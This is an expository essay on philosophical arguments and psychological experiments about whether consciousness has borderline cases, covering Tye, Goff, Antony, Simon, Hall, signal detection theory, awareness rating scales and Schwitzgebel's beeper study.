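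Tye also claims that we can tell just by thinking about consciousness that it has no borderline cases, as we can tell that nothing is red and green all over. He contrasts consciousness with life. To be alive is to have enough of a cluster of features, such as growing and reproducing, so we can easily describe something borderline alive. Tye thinks consciousness has no such definition. But the lack of a definition might explain why we find borderline cases hard to describe even if there are some. Schwitzgebel suggests that people in 1500 might have wrongly thought that being alive was all or nothing.

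Tye also accepts the argument on the other side. If consciousness were a physical property, it would have to be vague, such as an oscillation of *about* 40 hertz, so if it is sharp, it is not physical. But in that case it must have appeared suddenly during evolution, without explanation, and Tye finds that very hard to believe. In his 2021 book, *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, he presented this as a paradox in which consciousness seems to be both vague and not vague.

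Tye's solution is that part of what makes a state conscious, which he calls consciousness*, was there from the start. Consciousness* has no borderline cases, and the most basic particles have it. Quarks are conscious* without being conscious, because a conscious state must also represent something, such as a colour or a sound. Borderline cases of consciousness arise when it is indeterminate *what* a state represents. A rock is not conscious even though its particles are conscious*, because a whole made of conscious* particles is itself conscious* only when they are arranged in the right way. Tye compares this to a group of graceful dancers, who may not be graceful as an ensemble. He thinks the right arrangement in our case is a global workspace.

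It can be vague whether something has a global workspace. If it is borderline whether a snail has one, it seems to be borderline whether consciousness* has passed to any of the snail's states. Tye answers that consciousness* passes only when the condition is *definitely* met. If a nightclub admits only good-looking people, those who are borderline good-looking don't get in, and everyone is still either inside or outside. But this works for the nightclub because someone at the door decides each case. "Definitely good-looking" is itself vague, which is called higher-order vagueness, and so is "definitely has a global workspace". So either there is an exact point in the series from snails to people at which consciousness* passes to the whole, or there are borderline cases of its passing. An exact point would be the kind of arbitrary line that Tye rejected for physicalists, and borderline cases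 would mean giving up the claim that consciousness* is sharp in creatures like us.

In *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel objects that the two sides of the paradox are not equally strong. Tye says only that our inability to conceive of a borderline case is "prima facie evidence" that there are none. A materialist can look for another explanation of that inability, which seems a smaller change than adding a new property to quarks.

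Goff (2014), in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism*, argues that property dualists who accept the linguistic theory of vagueness are committed to panpsychism. Property dualists think that consciousness is a non-physical property of physical things. They often defend this view by arguing that we can conceive of zombies, creatures physically just like us but with no experience. Goff points out that this argument works only if the concept of consciousness reveals what consciousness is. Otherwise, consciousness might be a physical property without our realising it, and zombies would then be impossible even though we can conceive of them.

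Suppose a word is vague because nobody has chosen between its possible precise meanings. If the concept of consciousness reveals what consciousness is, we should be able to think of such meanings for "has an inner life", as we can for "tall". Goff cannot find any, apart from definitions in terms of function or behaviour, which dualists reject. He concludes that dualists who think the concept reveals what consciousness is must deny that it is ever vague whether something is conscious.

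Goff imagines God turning Lot's wife into a pillar of salt one particle at a time. If she is conscious at the beginning, the pillar is not conscious at the end, and it is never vague whether she is conscious, then a slight change to one particle must have ended her consciousness. That would require an extraordinarily specific law of nature. Goff compares it to a law that blue balloons turn pink when they are made from exact proportions of three kinds of elastic and inflated to one exact diameter. He thinks these dualists should sooner accept that the pillar is conscious, along with every other large object. He does not extend the argument to single particles, because a law that consciousness requires at least four particles, say, would be much less arbitrary.

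One can also reverse this argument. If salt is not conscious and no single particle could make the difference, then it is vague at some point whether Lot's wife is conscious, and the concept of consciousness does not reveal as much as these dualists need it to. In any case, Schwitzgebel doubts that one must know about a thing's borderline cases to know what it is. Someone can know that gold is the element with 79 protons without knowing how to classify a gold nucleus in the middle of splitting.

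Schwitzgebel acknowledges that his own argument can be reversed in a similar way. Someone who is certain that consciousness is sharp can conclude that it does not depend on anything that comes in degrees. They might turn instead to integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a measure of how far a system integrates information. If any amount above zero is enough, there is a sharp line, but Tye observes that thermometers would then be conscious. Whether one should believe in borderline consciousness therefore depends largely on whether one accepts that consciousness has a natural basis that comes in degrees, with no special point at which it becomes sufficient.

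## Could someone in a borderline state tell that they were in one?

If consciousness comes on gradually, anyone who wakes from a dreamless sleep may pass through a borderline state. Yet nobody seems able to point to such a state, though anyone who can use the word "bald" can point to men who are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. Some philosophers conclude from this that consciousness has no borderline cases.

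1. If a concept is vague, people who are competent with it can recognise its borderline cases, or at least conceive of them.
2. Nobody can recognise or conceive of a borderline case of consciousness.
3. So the concept of consciousness is not vague.

### Nothing that varies as hair does

Michael Antony defends a version of this argument in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008), which sets out four conditions for conceiving of a borderline case. To be competent with "bald", for instance, you must be able to imagine a row of men with gradually less hair, running from clearly not bald to clearly bald. For consciousness, we would need something that could vary as hair does. Sensations and points of view will not work, because anything that has them is already conscious. The organisation of a brain does vary gradually, but our concept of consciousness is neutral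 between materialism and its rivals, so it does not imply that this organisation is what makes something conscious. Antony concludes that the concepts of a conscious state and a conscious creature are both sharp.

This conclusion is about our concept of consciousness, which could be wrong. Antony (2006), in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness*, argued that common versions of the identity theory and functionalism are false *if* that concept is both sharp and correct. But he also compares consciousness with life. In 1750 people would not have counted viruses as borderline cases of life, and now we do. If our concept of consciousness could change in the same way, we can infer little from its present sharpness about whether snails are borderline cases of consciousness.

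In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon agrees with Antony's conclusion but not with his conditions. If the members of a series need only have something in common, consciousness easily meets the condition, because the members all exist. If a single dimension must explain which cases are clear and which are borderline, even "bald" may fail. Simon also points out that someone might consider functional complexity part of the concept of consciousness. Complexity comes in degrees, so this person could imagine the series that Antony says we cannot.

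### Simon's argument from zombies

Simon's own argument is about descriptions that show a sufficiently competent speaker what makes a case borderline, which Simon calls positive characterisations. For example, if you learn that Al is 5 feet 10 inches tall, in a room of ordinary-sized European men, you can see why it is hard to say whether he is tall. "Al is a borderline case of 'tall'" is not a positive characterisation, because it doesn't show why the case is borderline.

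Simon thinks every borderline case of every predicate has a positive characterisation. He argues that a case is borderline at least partly because speakers ought to treat it in a certain way, perhaps by withholding judgment, and that something about the case must make this the right way to treat it. He then discusses zombies, our physical duplicates without experience.

1. Given a positive characterisation, someone who knew all the rules for using the word could work out that the case was borderline.
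2. So, given a positive characterisation of a borderline case of "conscious", this person could work out that the creature was not determinately a zombie.
3. If zombies are conceivable, nobody could work this out from a purely physical or functional description, even with all the rules for using "conscious".
4. So no physical or functional description is a positive characterisation of a borderline case of "conscious".

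The argument does not require zombies to be possible, so even a materialist who thinks they are conceivable but impossible has to answer it. If it works, no description of a slug's nervous system, or of a signal that the brain almost broadcasts, can show us a borderline case of consciousness.

Simon also looks for positive characterisations that mention experience. One might describe someone who definitely feels either pain or nothing, where it is vague whether she feels pain. But then we would need a positive characterisation of that borderline case of pain. Descriptions of falling asleep or listening to ever quieter sounds may make us suspect vagueness, but they are equally compatible with a sharp cut-off that nobody can locate.

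He allows one possible exception. Russellian monists believe that physics describes only the structure and behaviour of matter, and that we would need to grasp matter's intrinsic nature to understand consciousness. If they are right, future concepts might let us characterise borderline cases that we cannot now.

The weak point is the claim that *every* borderline case has a positive characterisation. Simon's examples include "tall", "rich" and "orange", and anyone who understands these words knows what to look at: height, money or colour. If zombies are conceivable, we can understand "conscious" without knowing what to look at in a brain. So the examples give little reason to extend the claim to "conscious", and one could treat consciousness as an exception. Simon can reply with the example of "water". A mixture of three parts water to one part of some lookalike may be a borderline case of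 water, even though competent speakers can disagree about whether it is. He thinks the rules for using "water" still settle the matter. With "conscious", he thinks that even someone who had completely mastered the rules could not infer facts about experience from facts about brains. But that could equally mean that something other than those rules makes a case of consciousness borderline.

### Asking what a borderline state is like

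Schwitzgebel thinks the demand to conceive of a borderline state is self-defeating. In a blog post, *On the Apparent Inconceivability of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), he compares it to requiring people to prove they are incompetent by filling in a form, when filling it in proves they are competent. People want to know what a borderline state is like before they will believe it exists, but by definition it is not determinately like anything. A filter that shows only determinately bald men would likewise hide any borderline bald men in a crowd.

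We can still conceive of borderline states abstractly, as whatever lies between the clear cases. Similarly, imaginary numbers are consistent and useful even though nobody can count 3*i* sheep. A good theory would also help. Schwitzgebel imagines that we know information is determinately conscious in a workspace of size X and determinately not conscious in one of size X − 1,000, with no sudden change in between. We could then study workspaces of size X − 360 and X − 742, and might gradually stop wanting to know what it is like to have one.

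Antony had anticipated a similar objection, that the only reason we cannot conceive of borderline conscious states is that we cannot introspect them. He answers that a failure of introspection does not show that the boundary is vague, and that imagining the boundary means imagining what the states near it are like. Schwitzgebel accepts the first point, since he believes in borderline cases for other reasons, but he thinks the second only repeats the demand to imagine what borderline states are like. Even if that demand were fair, our failure to meet it might mean only that we are not fully competent with the concept of consciousness.

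A different worry is that borderline baldness is easy to conceive of partly because one clearly bald man can be nearer to it than another. It is harder to think of two clearly conscious states, one of which is nearer to being unconscious. Schwitzgebel replies that not every vague concept works the way "bald" does. Cars, buses and motorcycles all seem equally clear cases of vehicles, but a piece of cardboard used as a sled is a borderline case.

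All this explains why we cannot imagine a borderline state from the inside, but it leaves open whether someone in one could know that they were.

### Hall on recognising borderline cases

Geoffrey Hall's 2022 reply is about knowledge. It begins with a strong version of the first premise of the argument from recognition. On this version, whenever something is a borderline case, some competent person is in a position to know that it is. For example, if a snail is a borderline case of consciousness, some competent person is in a position to know that.

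1. By the strong premise, someone is in a position to know that the snail is a borderline case.
2. By Preclusion, nobody is in a position to know that something is so if it is borderline whether it is so.
3. So it is not borderline whether the snail is a borderline case.
4. The snail *is* a borderline case, so it is determinately a borderline case.

This reasoning applies to any vague term, so if it is sound, every borderline case is determinately borderline. But if there is higher-order vagueness, some borderline cases are not determinately borderline. Anyone who accepts both Preclusion and higher-order vagueness therefore has to reject the strong premise, for "bald" as much as for "conscious".

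We cannot keep the strong premise by saying that a case is not borderline whenever it is unclear whether it is borderline, because this leads to a contradiction. Suppose it is unclear whether the tone at level 4 is a borderline case of a tone the listener hears. By the strong premise, someone could know that this is unclear, so by the same reasoning it is *determinately* unclear. But if every borderline case is determinately borderline, and it is determinately unclear whether this tone is borderline, then the tone is determinately not borderline. This contradicts the supposition that it was unclear whether the tone was borderline.

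Hall relies on higher-order vagueness, which not everyone will accept. Bolton (2018), in *Higher-Order Vagueness*, argues that the traditional definition of a vague expression, as one with borderline cases and no knowable sharp boundaries, implies higher-order vagueness, and treats this as an objection to the definition. But not all doubts about higher-order vagueness help Hall's opponents. If Wright is correct that there are no definite borderline cases, Preclusion implies that nobody can know that anything is a borderline case. Recognising borderline cases could then hardly be a test of whether a concept is vague.

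Hall's opponents could adopt a weaker premise, that competent people can recognise *some* of a vague concept's borderline cases. Hall's reasoning so far doesn't refute this, since level 3 might be determinately borderline and the listener might know that it is. The weaker premise is all they need, because they say that nobody has ever recognised a borderline case of consciousness.

Simon denies that all competent speakers are in a position to know which cases are borderline, because he thinks competence is mainly using a word properly. But he thinks someone who also knew the rules for using the word, and knew that those rules were specific to borderline cases, would be in a position to know which cases are borderline. If Preclusion applies to such an expert, Simon's thesis makes every borderline case determinately borderline. He could answer that Preclusion applies only to ordinary people,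 which is how Dorr cautiously states it.

### Why borderline consciousness would stay hidden

Because of the weaker premise, Hall also needs to explain why nobody recognises even one borderline case of consciousness. Suppose Ana is asleep and it is borderline whether she is conscious. Even in dreamless sleep, she would know her phone number in the sense that she could recall it if she woke up. But she would not know it *occurrently*, that is, have it actively in mind. Hall's explanation assumes that only a conscious subject has occurrent knowledge.

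If Ana is not conscious, she has no occurrent knowledge, so she does not occurrently know that she is in a borderline state. If she is conscious, she might know it. But she cannot *determinately* know it, because then she would determinately be conscious, and her case would not be borderline. So it is at best borderline whether she knows what state she is in. Baldness is different because it does not affect anyone's ability to think, so a man who is borderline bald can see in the mirror that he is.

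By Preclusion, if it is borderline whether Ana is conscious, she is not in a position to know that she is conscious. But if she were thinking "it is borderline whether I am conscious", she could presumably notice that she was thinking and infer that she was conscious. So she cannot know by reflection that she is in a borderline state, provided that people who are thinking can always notice that they are thinking. Williamson would question whether they always can.

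One could also question whether Ana's knowledge has to be occurrent. Suppose scientists had a correct theory of consciousness and told her at bedtime that she would be in a borderline state at 3.04. At 3.04 she would still know this in the way she knows her phone number, but she would have learned it from the scientists, not through introspection.

Or she might remember the state after waking up, when she is fully conscious and capable of occurrent knowledge. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, a reader described having retinal surgery under a local anaesthetic and hearing the surgeon and the anaesthetist talk without being aware of what they said. The reader counted this patchy experience as a borderline case of consciousness. Schwitzgebel answered that if there was determinately *some* experience, however little, the patient was determinately conscious. There might also have been borderline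 moments, but there would have been nothing determinate about them to remember.

Someone else might deny that occurrent knowledge requires consciousness. Perhaps Ana's brain could keep track of its own condition and use this information while she was determinately unconscious. If that counts as occurrent knowledge, Hall's explanation fails as it stands, although it would be odd to call what her brain was doing introspection.

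Hall's explanation also rules out only *determinate* knowledge. If borderline knowledge were enough for recognition, people might sort of recognise a borderline state every time they fell asleep. But this doesn't help Hall's opponents, because they say that we plainly recognise borderline baldness but don't recognise borderline consciousness at all.

A more serious limitation is that the explanation applies only when it is borderline whether the subject is conscious *at all*. The listener in the experiment is wide awake and has occurrent knowledge. If it is borderline whether the tone is part of her experience, Hall's explanation does not rule out her knowing that it is. Perhaps she does know this when neither "yes" nor "no" seems right to her, but she might hesitate in the same way if the tone definitely was or was not part of her experience and she could not tell which. Hall therefore has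 a better answer to Simon than to Antony. Simon argues only that it is never vague whether a creature is conscious at a given time, and accepts that it can be vague whether an experience is a pain or a tickle. Antony starts from individual conscious states.

Hall adds that other people's evidence does not settle the matter either. They could scan Ana's brain and watch her eyes, but two theories of consciousness may imply opposite conclusions from the same scan. This obstacle may be temporary, because if we knew the correct theory, as in Schwitzgebel's example of the workspace, we might be able to tell from a scan that Ana was a borderline case. Ana herself would still be unable to tell, because her inability does not come from a lack of scientific knowledge.

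### If people can know in borderline cases

Hall's first argument relies on Preclusion, which Dorr and David Barnett reject. Dorr accepts only that nobody *determinately* knows the answer in a borderline case. On his view, when someone sees a glass about two-thirds full, it is typically indeterminate whether she knows that it is pretty full.

Dorr's argument begins with excluded middle, by which the glass either is pretty full or is not. If we add Preclusion, we have to say that it is one or the other and that no human being can know which. Dorr finds this "deeply repugnant to common sense". It would also follow that everyone has a mass to the nearest gram that no scales, however accurate, could reveal. Epistemicists accept these consequences. Dorr thinks the consequences make their view so hard to believe, and that anyone else who accepts both excluded middle and Preclusion has to accept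 them too.

Some defenders of Preclusion appeal to introspection. They find it obvious that they do not believe the glass is pretty full when they think it is indeterminate whether it is. Dorr suggests that they may be misdescribing what they find. If someone asked him whether he *believed* that the glass was pretty full, he would say "sort of". If Dorr is right, it is indeterminate whether these philosophers believe that the glass is pretty full, and they are wrong to think introspection shows that they definitely lack this belief.

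Barnett argued in 2011 that vagueness rules out clear knowledge but not knowledge. He considers a word, "bald\*", that applies to people according to how they strike competent speakers. Suppose it is vague whether Harry strikes Sophie as bald\*. If he does, then perhaps he is bald\* and she knows it, even though it is vague whether he is and vague whether she knows. One objection is that competent speakers are ambivalent about borderline cases and therefore do not know the answer. This is plausible for Sophie, who is wide awake and looking at Harry, but less plausible for Ana, since it may not be determinate that she has any thoughts to be ambivalent about.

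If Dorr and Barnett are right, Hall's first argument no longer works as stated. Someone might know that the snail was a borderline case even though it was borderline whether it was one. It could then be true that competent people can recognise every borderline case, as long as it was sometimes indeterminate whether they could. But if Hall's opponents mean that competent people can *determinately* know of every borderline case that it is borderline, Hall does not need Preclusion, because whatever someone determinately knows is determinately so. The opponents probably mean this, since they are impressed by how plainly we recognise borderline baldness.

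Hall's explanation of why borderline consciousness stays hidden does not depend on Preclusion. If Preclusion is true, Ana does not know whether she is conscious, but if it is false, it may be indeterminate whether she knows that she is conscious, just as it is indeterminate whether she is. The second possibility will appeal to anyone who thinks that a conscious being is always in a position to know that it is conscious. Together with Preclusion, that view implies that the subject in a borderline case is never conscious, and it is then hard to see what could be borderline about the case.

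Either way, Ana cannot determinately tell that she is in a borderline state, so we should not expect people to find such states by looking for them. Suppose many people have looked carefully and found none. That result is certain if no such states exist, and very likely even if some do. If it is 90 per cent likely when some exist, someone who began with a credence of 0.5 in borderline consciousness should lower it only to about 0.47. The credence should fall a little because Hall's explanation does not cover people who are awake, like the listener, who might have recognised a borderline case if there were any. It should not rise, since a search is never more likely to fail because there is something to find. Schwitzgebel accepts that our inability to characterise borderline cases might be a reason to doubt them if we could not explain that inability and had no other grounds for believing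 in them. He thinks we can explain it, and that his argument against the alternatives gives us such grounds.

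## What do people report at the edge of awareness?

Hall's explanation of why nobody recognises borderline consciousness applies to sleepers like Ana, not to people who are wide awake. Psychologists have often asked wide-awake people what they see when a stimulus is barely perceptible. One might expect their reports to fade gradually if awareness does, and to jump from "nothing" to "clear" if awareness has a sharp boundary. Experiments have produced both patterns.

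### All-or-none and graded ratings

People often miss the second of two targets in a rapid stream of images if it comes a few hundred milliseconds after the first, an effect psychologists call the attentional blink. Sergent and Dehaene (2004), in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, asked people to rate how visible a target word was during the blink. Their scale had 21 positions, according to the review *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, and only the two ends had labels. Participants mostly used the scale in an all-or-none way. They either identified the word as well as they would have outside the blink or did not detect it at all. Global workspace theorists would expect this, since they think information either spreads widely through the brain or fails to.

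In the same year, Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard introduced the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which has four steps. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, explain where the steps came from. The experimenters showed people triangles, circles and squares for between 16 and 192 milliseconds and asked how they would naturally rate the clarity of what they saw. Everyone chose a scale with several points, and they generally agreed on four. In later experiments, people who reported seeing a shape more clearly also tended to identify it faster and more accurately. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* reprints the original wording, which comes to roughly this:

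| Step | Experience of the stimulus | Answer about what it was |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | None | A mere guess |
| Brief glimpse | A feeling that something appeared, but nothing more specific | Nothing to go on |
| Almost clear experience | Some aspects more vivid than others | Almost certain |
| Clear experience | Unambiguous | No doubt |

People use the middle steps. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues also gave the scale to GR, a patient who reported no visual experience in the upper right of the visual field, and concluded that GR had degraded conscious vision there. This might not have shown up if GR could answer only "yes" or "no".

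Overgaard (2006), in *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, responded to Sergent and Dehaene by comparing methods of report. But the two results may not conflict, since the tasks differed as well as the methods. In other experiments, awareness was more graded when people judged a masked stimulus's colour than when they judged a number. Perhaps recognising a word is also closer to all-or-none than glimpsing a shape. Another proposal, the partial awareness hypothesis, is that a person can become aware of some features of a stimulus and not others. Someone who sees that a word is red but cannot read it might then choose a middle rating, although her awareness of each feature is all-or-none.

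Later research mostly favours the graded side. *Perceptual Awareness Occurs Along a Graded Continuum* reports data from 112 adults in four kinds of experiment, including the attentional blink. Participants used a continuous scale to reproduce what they had seen. A model that placed all the responses along one continuum fitted the data well. If people had either seen the stimulus well or missed it completely, their answers should have been a mixture of good matches and random guesses. This is good evidence that people's *information* about a stimulus is graded, but they might use some of that information without being aware of it.

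In *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load*, Kumar and Srinivasan (2026) asked people how clearly they had seen a grey photograph shown for a tenth of a second with six letters on top of it. Participants first said whether the letters included an X or an N, then whether the scene was indoors or outdoors, and then rated how clearly they had seen the photograph on a four-step scale. The letter task was easy when the other five letters were all Os and harder when they varied. The first experiment, with usable data from 25 people, varied the photographs' contrast. Average ratings rose from low to high over a range of contrasts about 60 per cent wider when the letter task was hard than when it was easy. The second experiment, with 37 people, varied the amount of visual noise in the photographs, and the range was almost twice as wide when the letter task was hard.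 In both experiments, people chose the rating "brief glimpse" more often when the letter task was hard.

Kumar and Srinivasan think their results support graded theories, but they say the experiments are not a decisive test, because a smooth average can come from all-or-none trials. Suppose a viewer sees each photograph either perfectly or not at all, and the contrast she needs varies evenly between 9 and 15 per cent from trial to trial. At 12 per cent she will give the top rating half the time and the bottom rating the other half, so her average will be in the middle. The "brief glimpse" ratings are better evidence, because this viewer would never give one. Kumar and Srinivasan also argue against the partial awareness hypothesis, because ratings became more graded for a single feature, the overall gist of the scene. But gist is more complex than colour, so someone might clearly see a patch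 of sky and nothing else, and reasonably call that a brief glimpse.

### Two listeners who hear equally well

Any rating also depends on how much evidence a person requires before giving it. Signal detection theory separates this requirement from how well she perceives. It assumes that every trial produces an internal signal whose strength varies randomly but is higher on average when there is a stimulus. She says "yes" when the signal exceeds a cut-off, called her criterion. Her sensitivity is the difference between the average signal with and without a stimulus, measured in standard deviations.

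Suppose Ruth and Colin each listen for a faint tone on 200 trials, half of them silent. Each person's signal averages 0 on silent trials and 2 on trials with a tone, with a standard deviation of 1. Ruth says "yes" whenever her signal is above 0.5, while Colin says it only when his is above 1.5.

| | Ruth | Colin |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" on 100 trials with a tone (hits) | 93 | 69 |
| "Yes" on 100 silent trials (false alarms) | 31 | 7 |
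| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Ruth reports hearing the tone much more often, but she is no better at telling tones from silence. An experimenter can work this out from their answers alone. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, give the standard formulas:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

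*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Ruth's hit rate of 93 per cent becomes 1.5 and her false alarm rate of 31 per cent becomes −0.5, so her *d′* is 2.0 and her *c* is −0.5. Psychologists call a criterion liberal when *c* is negative, meaning that the person says "yes" readily, and conservative when *c* is positive, meaning that the person is cautious about saying it.

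On a trial where the signal is 1.0, Ruth will say "yes" and Colin will say "no". This doesn't show that she hears the tone and he doesn't, because people can change their criterion for reasons that have nothing to do with hearing. Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, changed participants' criterion with small fines. The participants watched a rapid series of line textures and looked for a square. In some blocks, they heard an unpleasant tone and lost some pay when they missed a square. In other blocks, they got the same penalty when they reported a square that wasn't there.

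In the first experiment, 16 people answered yes or no. Their average criterion was −0.30 when misses were costly and 0.73 when false alarms were costly, while *d′* rose only from 2.12 to 2.39. Under the simple model I used for Ruth and Colin, an observer with these averages would report about 91 per cent of the squares in the first case and 68 per cent in the second.

In the second experiment, 26 different people used the Perceptual Awareness Scale and were told to report what they actually experienced, whatever the feedback. The average criterion still moved from −0.59 to 0.60, while *d′* went from 1.29 to 1.59. By the same calculation, someone with these averages would report at least some experience of a square on almost half of the trials without one when misses were costly, and on about 8 per cent when false alarms were costly. It is hard to believe that a small fine made people see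 that many extra squares. About two thirds of the consciousness researchers surveyed at an earlier conference said they did not think such shifts involve changes in conscious perception.

Moving the criterion also distorts comparisons of brain activity on "seen" and "unseen" trials. Suppose four trials produce signals of strength 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the observer reports every signal of 2 or more, the average signal is 1 on "unseen" trials and 3 on "seen" ones. If she reports only 4, the averages rise to 2 and 4. A cautious observer therefore seems to have more brain activity related to the stimulus both when she is aware of it and when she is not. Fahrenfort and colleagues found an effect of this kind in their participants' brain recordings.

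Sandberg and Overgaard (2025), in *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’*, reply that nobody had claimed the scale was immune to such effects, and that punishment can disrupt almost any psychological test, including a test of extraversion. They also object to an instruction to choose the lowest step only if "100% convinced" that there was no square, because it makes the rating depend on confidence rather than experience. Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Response to comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity’*, answer that all their feedback was truthful, and that similar shifts occur without punishment when targets become more or less common. Sandberg and Overgaard are right that the fines are little evidence of how large the problem is in ordinary experiments. But both sides accept that a rating of "no experience"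 does not establish that there was no experience.

### Deciding whether one saw anything

Signal detection theory does not explain how people judge their own awareness. Fleming (2019), in *Awareness as Inference in a Higher-Order State Space*, proposes that they make a decision about visibility. In this account, one level of the brain's model of the world represents what might be there, such as a circle or a square. A higher level represents only whether anything is there, and reports like "I saw it" depend on this level.

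If *A* stands for whether something is present, *W* for the possible contents and *X* for the sensory signal, the brain estimates

*P*(*A* | *X*) ∝ *P*(*A*) Σ *P*(*W* | *A*) *P*(*X* | *W*), where the sum is over the possible contents.

Suppose an experimenter runs 1,000 trials. The screen is blank on 500, shows stripes tilted left on 250, and shows stripes tilted right on 250. A certain weak signal occurs on 100 of the blank trials, 125 of the left-tilted ones and 25 of the right-tilted ones. When it occurs, the chance that there were stripes is 150 in 250, or 60 per cent, so an observer who has learned these frequencies should say that she saw something. If the experimenter adds another 1,000 blank trials, the signal will occur on 200 of those, at the same rate as before. The chance of stripes given the signal then falls to a third, so she should now say that she saw nothing. But if there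 *were* stripes, they were still five times as likely to tilt left as right. She could therefore deny seeing any stripes and still be good at guessing which way they tilted.

In Fleming's simulations, the probability of a "seen" report rises gradually with the strength of the signal. But because "present" covers many possible contents and "absent" only one, the level of the model that represents contents changes much more, on average, for "seen" reports. This resembles the surge of brain activity that workspace theorists call ignition. A surge might therefore accompany a decision that something is present even if the evidence for it had built up gradually. Fleming's model is about reports, however, and he deliberately leaves open whether people have experiences they cannot report.

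Elizabeth Irvine has objected that clarity ratings do not give different people a shared scale. Clarity correlates with accuracy within each participant, which gives us reason to think that Colin's "almost clear" experiences are clearer than his "brief glimpses", but does not show whether his "almost clear" is as clear as Ruth's. Agreeing on the labels does not solve the problem, because people can agree on the word "warm" and apply it at different temperatures. Experimenters make comparison harder still by changing the wording between studies, a practice criticised in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*. Ramsøy and Overgaard originally collected separate ratings for colour, shape and position, but many later researchers have asked only about "the stimulus".

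### Do you feel your feet in your shoes?

In the experiments described so far, people were looking for the stimulus. Philosophers and psychologists disagree even more about whether people experience things they aren't paying attention to. In *Do You Have Constant Tactile Experience of Your Feet in Your Shoes?*, Schwitzgebel contrasts two views. William James and John Searle thought that consciousness is abundant: you constantly feel your shoes and hear the traffic, if only dimly. Julian Jaynes, Arien Mack and Irvin Rock thought that it is sparse, and you experience only the few things you attend to.

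You cannot learn whether you feel your feet when you aren't attending to them by checking, because checking draws your attention to them. A child who opens the refrigerator to see whether the light is on may similarly conclude that it is always on, because opening the door turns it on.

Mack and Rock defended the sparse view with experiments on inattentional blindness. They asked people to judge which arm of a cross was longer, and many failed to report an unexpected shape that appeared nearby. Nartker and colleagues ran similar experiments with about 25,000 people, who each saw only one unexpected stimulus. In the first experiment, a red line appeared beside the cross, and 28.6 per cent said they had noticed nothing unusual. When those people were told about the line and asked which side it was on, 63.6 per cent answered correctly, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. In another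 experiment, the researchers showed some people no extra line but still asked whether they had noticed anything. This let them calculate a criterion, which was conservative (*c* = 0.31), meaning that people were biased towards saying they had noticed nothing.

The people who said "no" may therefore have been cautious about reporting something they had dimly seen. However, these are group results, and most of those people could have been entirely blind to the line. If 27 per cent of them knew where it was and the rest guessed, about 64 per cent would be correct. A correct answer also does not show that someone experienced the line, since on Fleming's model a person can have information about a stimulus that she judges to be absent.

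Schwitzgebel tried to catch people before they had thought about the question. He lent beepers to 21 people, about half of them philosophy graduate students, who wore them for three or four hours a day on four days. When the beeper went off at random, they noted what they had been experiencing just before. Some reported everything, while others reported only on vision, touch, the far right of their visual field or their left foot. He interviewed them for an hour within a day. There was usually too little time to cover every moment, and he counted only those they discussed. To clarify the question, he asked those who denied having any visual experience whether someone with no visual experience at all could have felt exactly as they did.

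| Type of experience | People | Range of individual rates | Median rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any visual experience | 13 | 56% to 100% | 100% |
| Far right of the visual field | 4 | 50% to 89% | 63% |
| Any tactile experience | 8 | 50% to 89% | 76.5% |
| Left foot | 4 | 16% to 92% | 49% |

Of the four people who reported on their left foot, two felt it in few samples (3 of 19 and 4 of 22) and two felt it in most (12 of 15 and 11 of 12). Participants were almost evenly split between the sparse and abundant views at the start, but all of them ended up somewhere in between, and many seemed surprised.

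Schwitzgebel would like to accept their verdict but has too many doubts. People may have reported experiences that the beep itself created, or remembered what was in front of them and assumed they had experienced it. They may also have forgotten faint experiences before they could write them down. Nor can we tell from his figures how common borderline cases are, because he counted "leaning yes" as yes and "leaning no" as no, and left undecided samples out of the analysis. Most participants had few undecided samples, but those are where we might expect to find borderline cases.

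### Error, different words or no fact

People may differ in how often they feel their feet, which might explain some of the variation among the four participants. But James and Jaynes were making claims about human experience in general, and their disagreement has at least three possible explanations.

One of them may have been wrong. Someone who keeps checking whether he can feel his feet could easily mistake an experience that is always available for one that is always present, and someone who forgets faint experiences at once could easily conclude that he never had them. Schwitzgebel thinks the two sides generally mean the same thing by "experience" and disagree about how much of it there is.

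Or the participants may have used the word differently. Schwitzgebel admits he cannot rule this out. He defines "consciousness" by example, and he has to leave unattended sensations out of the examples because including them would beg the question. More than one concept could fit the examples that remain. But if people who favoured the sparse view had meant "attended" by "experienced", they could not have discovered that they had unattended experiences. Nearly every participant was confident of having had an unattended experience at least once, including some who began with a very sparse view. The interviews might have changed what they meant by the word, but then they would have had less reason to be surprised.

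Finally, there may be no fact about who was right. Schwitzgebel lists Daniel Dennett among the supporters of the sparse view, but Dennett's argument in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) challenges both sides. If a disc appears briefly and a ring then appears around the place where it was, people often report only the ring. Perhaps they consciously saw the disc and the ring then erased their memory of it, or perhaps the ring stopped them from ever seeing it consciously. Dennett argued that both accounts predict the same speech and behavior, and the same brain events at the same times. They differ only over whether the disc became conscious before it was lost, and he thought there was no further fact to decide this, because no point in the brain marks where consciousness begins. One could say the same about pressure on an unattended foot. The brain registers it and soon loses track of it, and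 on Dennett's view there need be no further fact about whether the person briefly felt it.

Critics object that facts can exist even if nobody can find them, as epistemicists say of the boundaries of vague words. Dennett's argument is stronger if we already think, as he did, that consciousness consists in something like the availability of information, because once we have described how available the information was, there seems to be nothing else to know. It will not persuade someone who thinks experience is something more than its effects.

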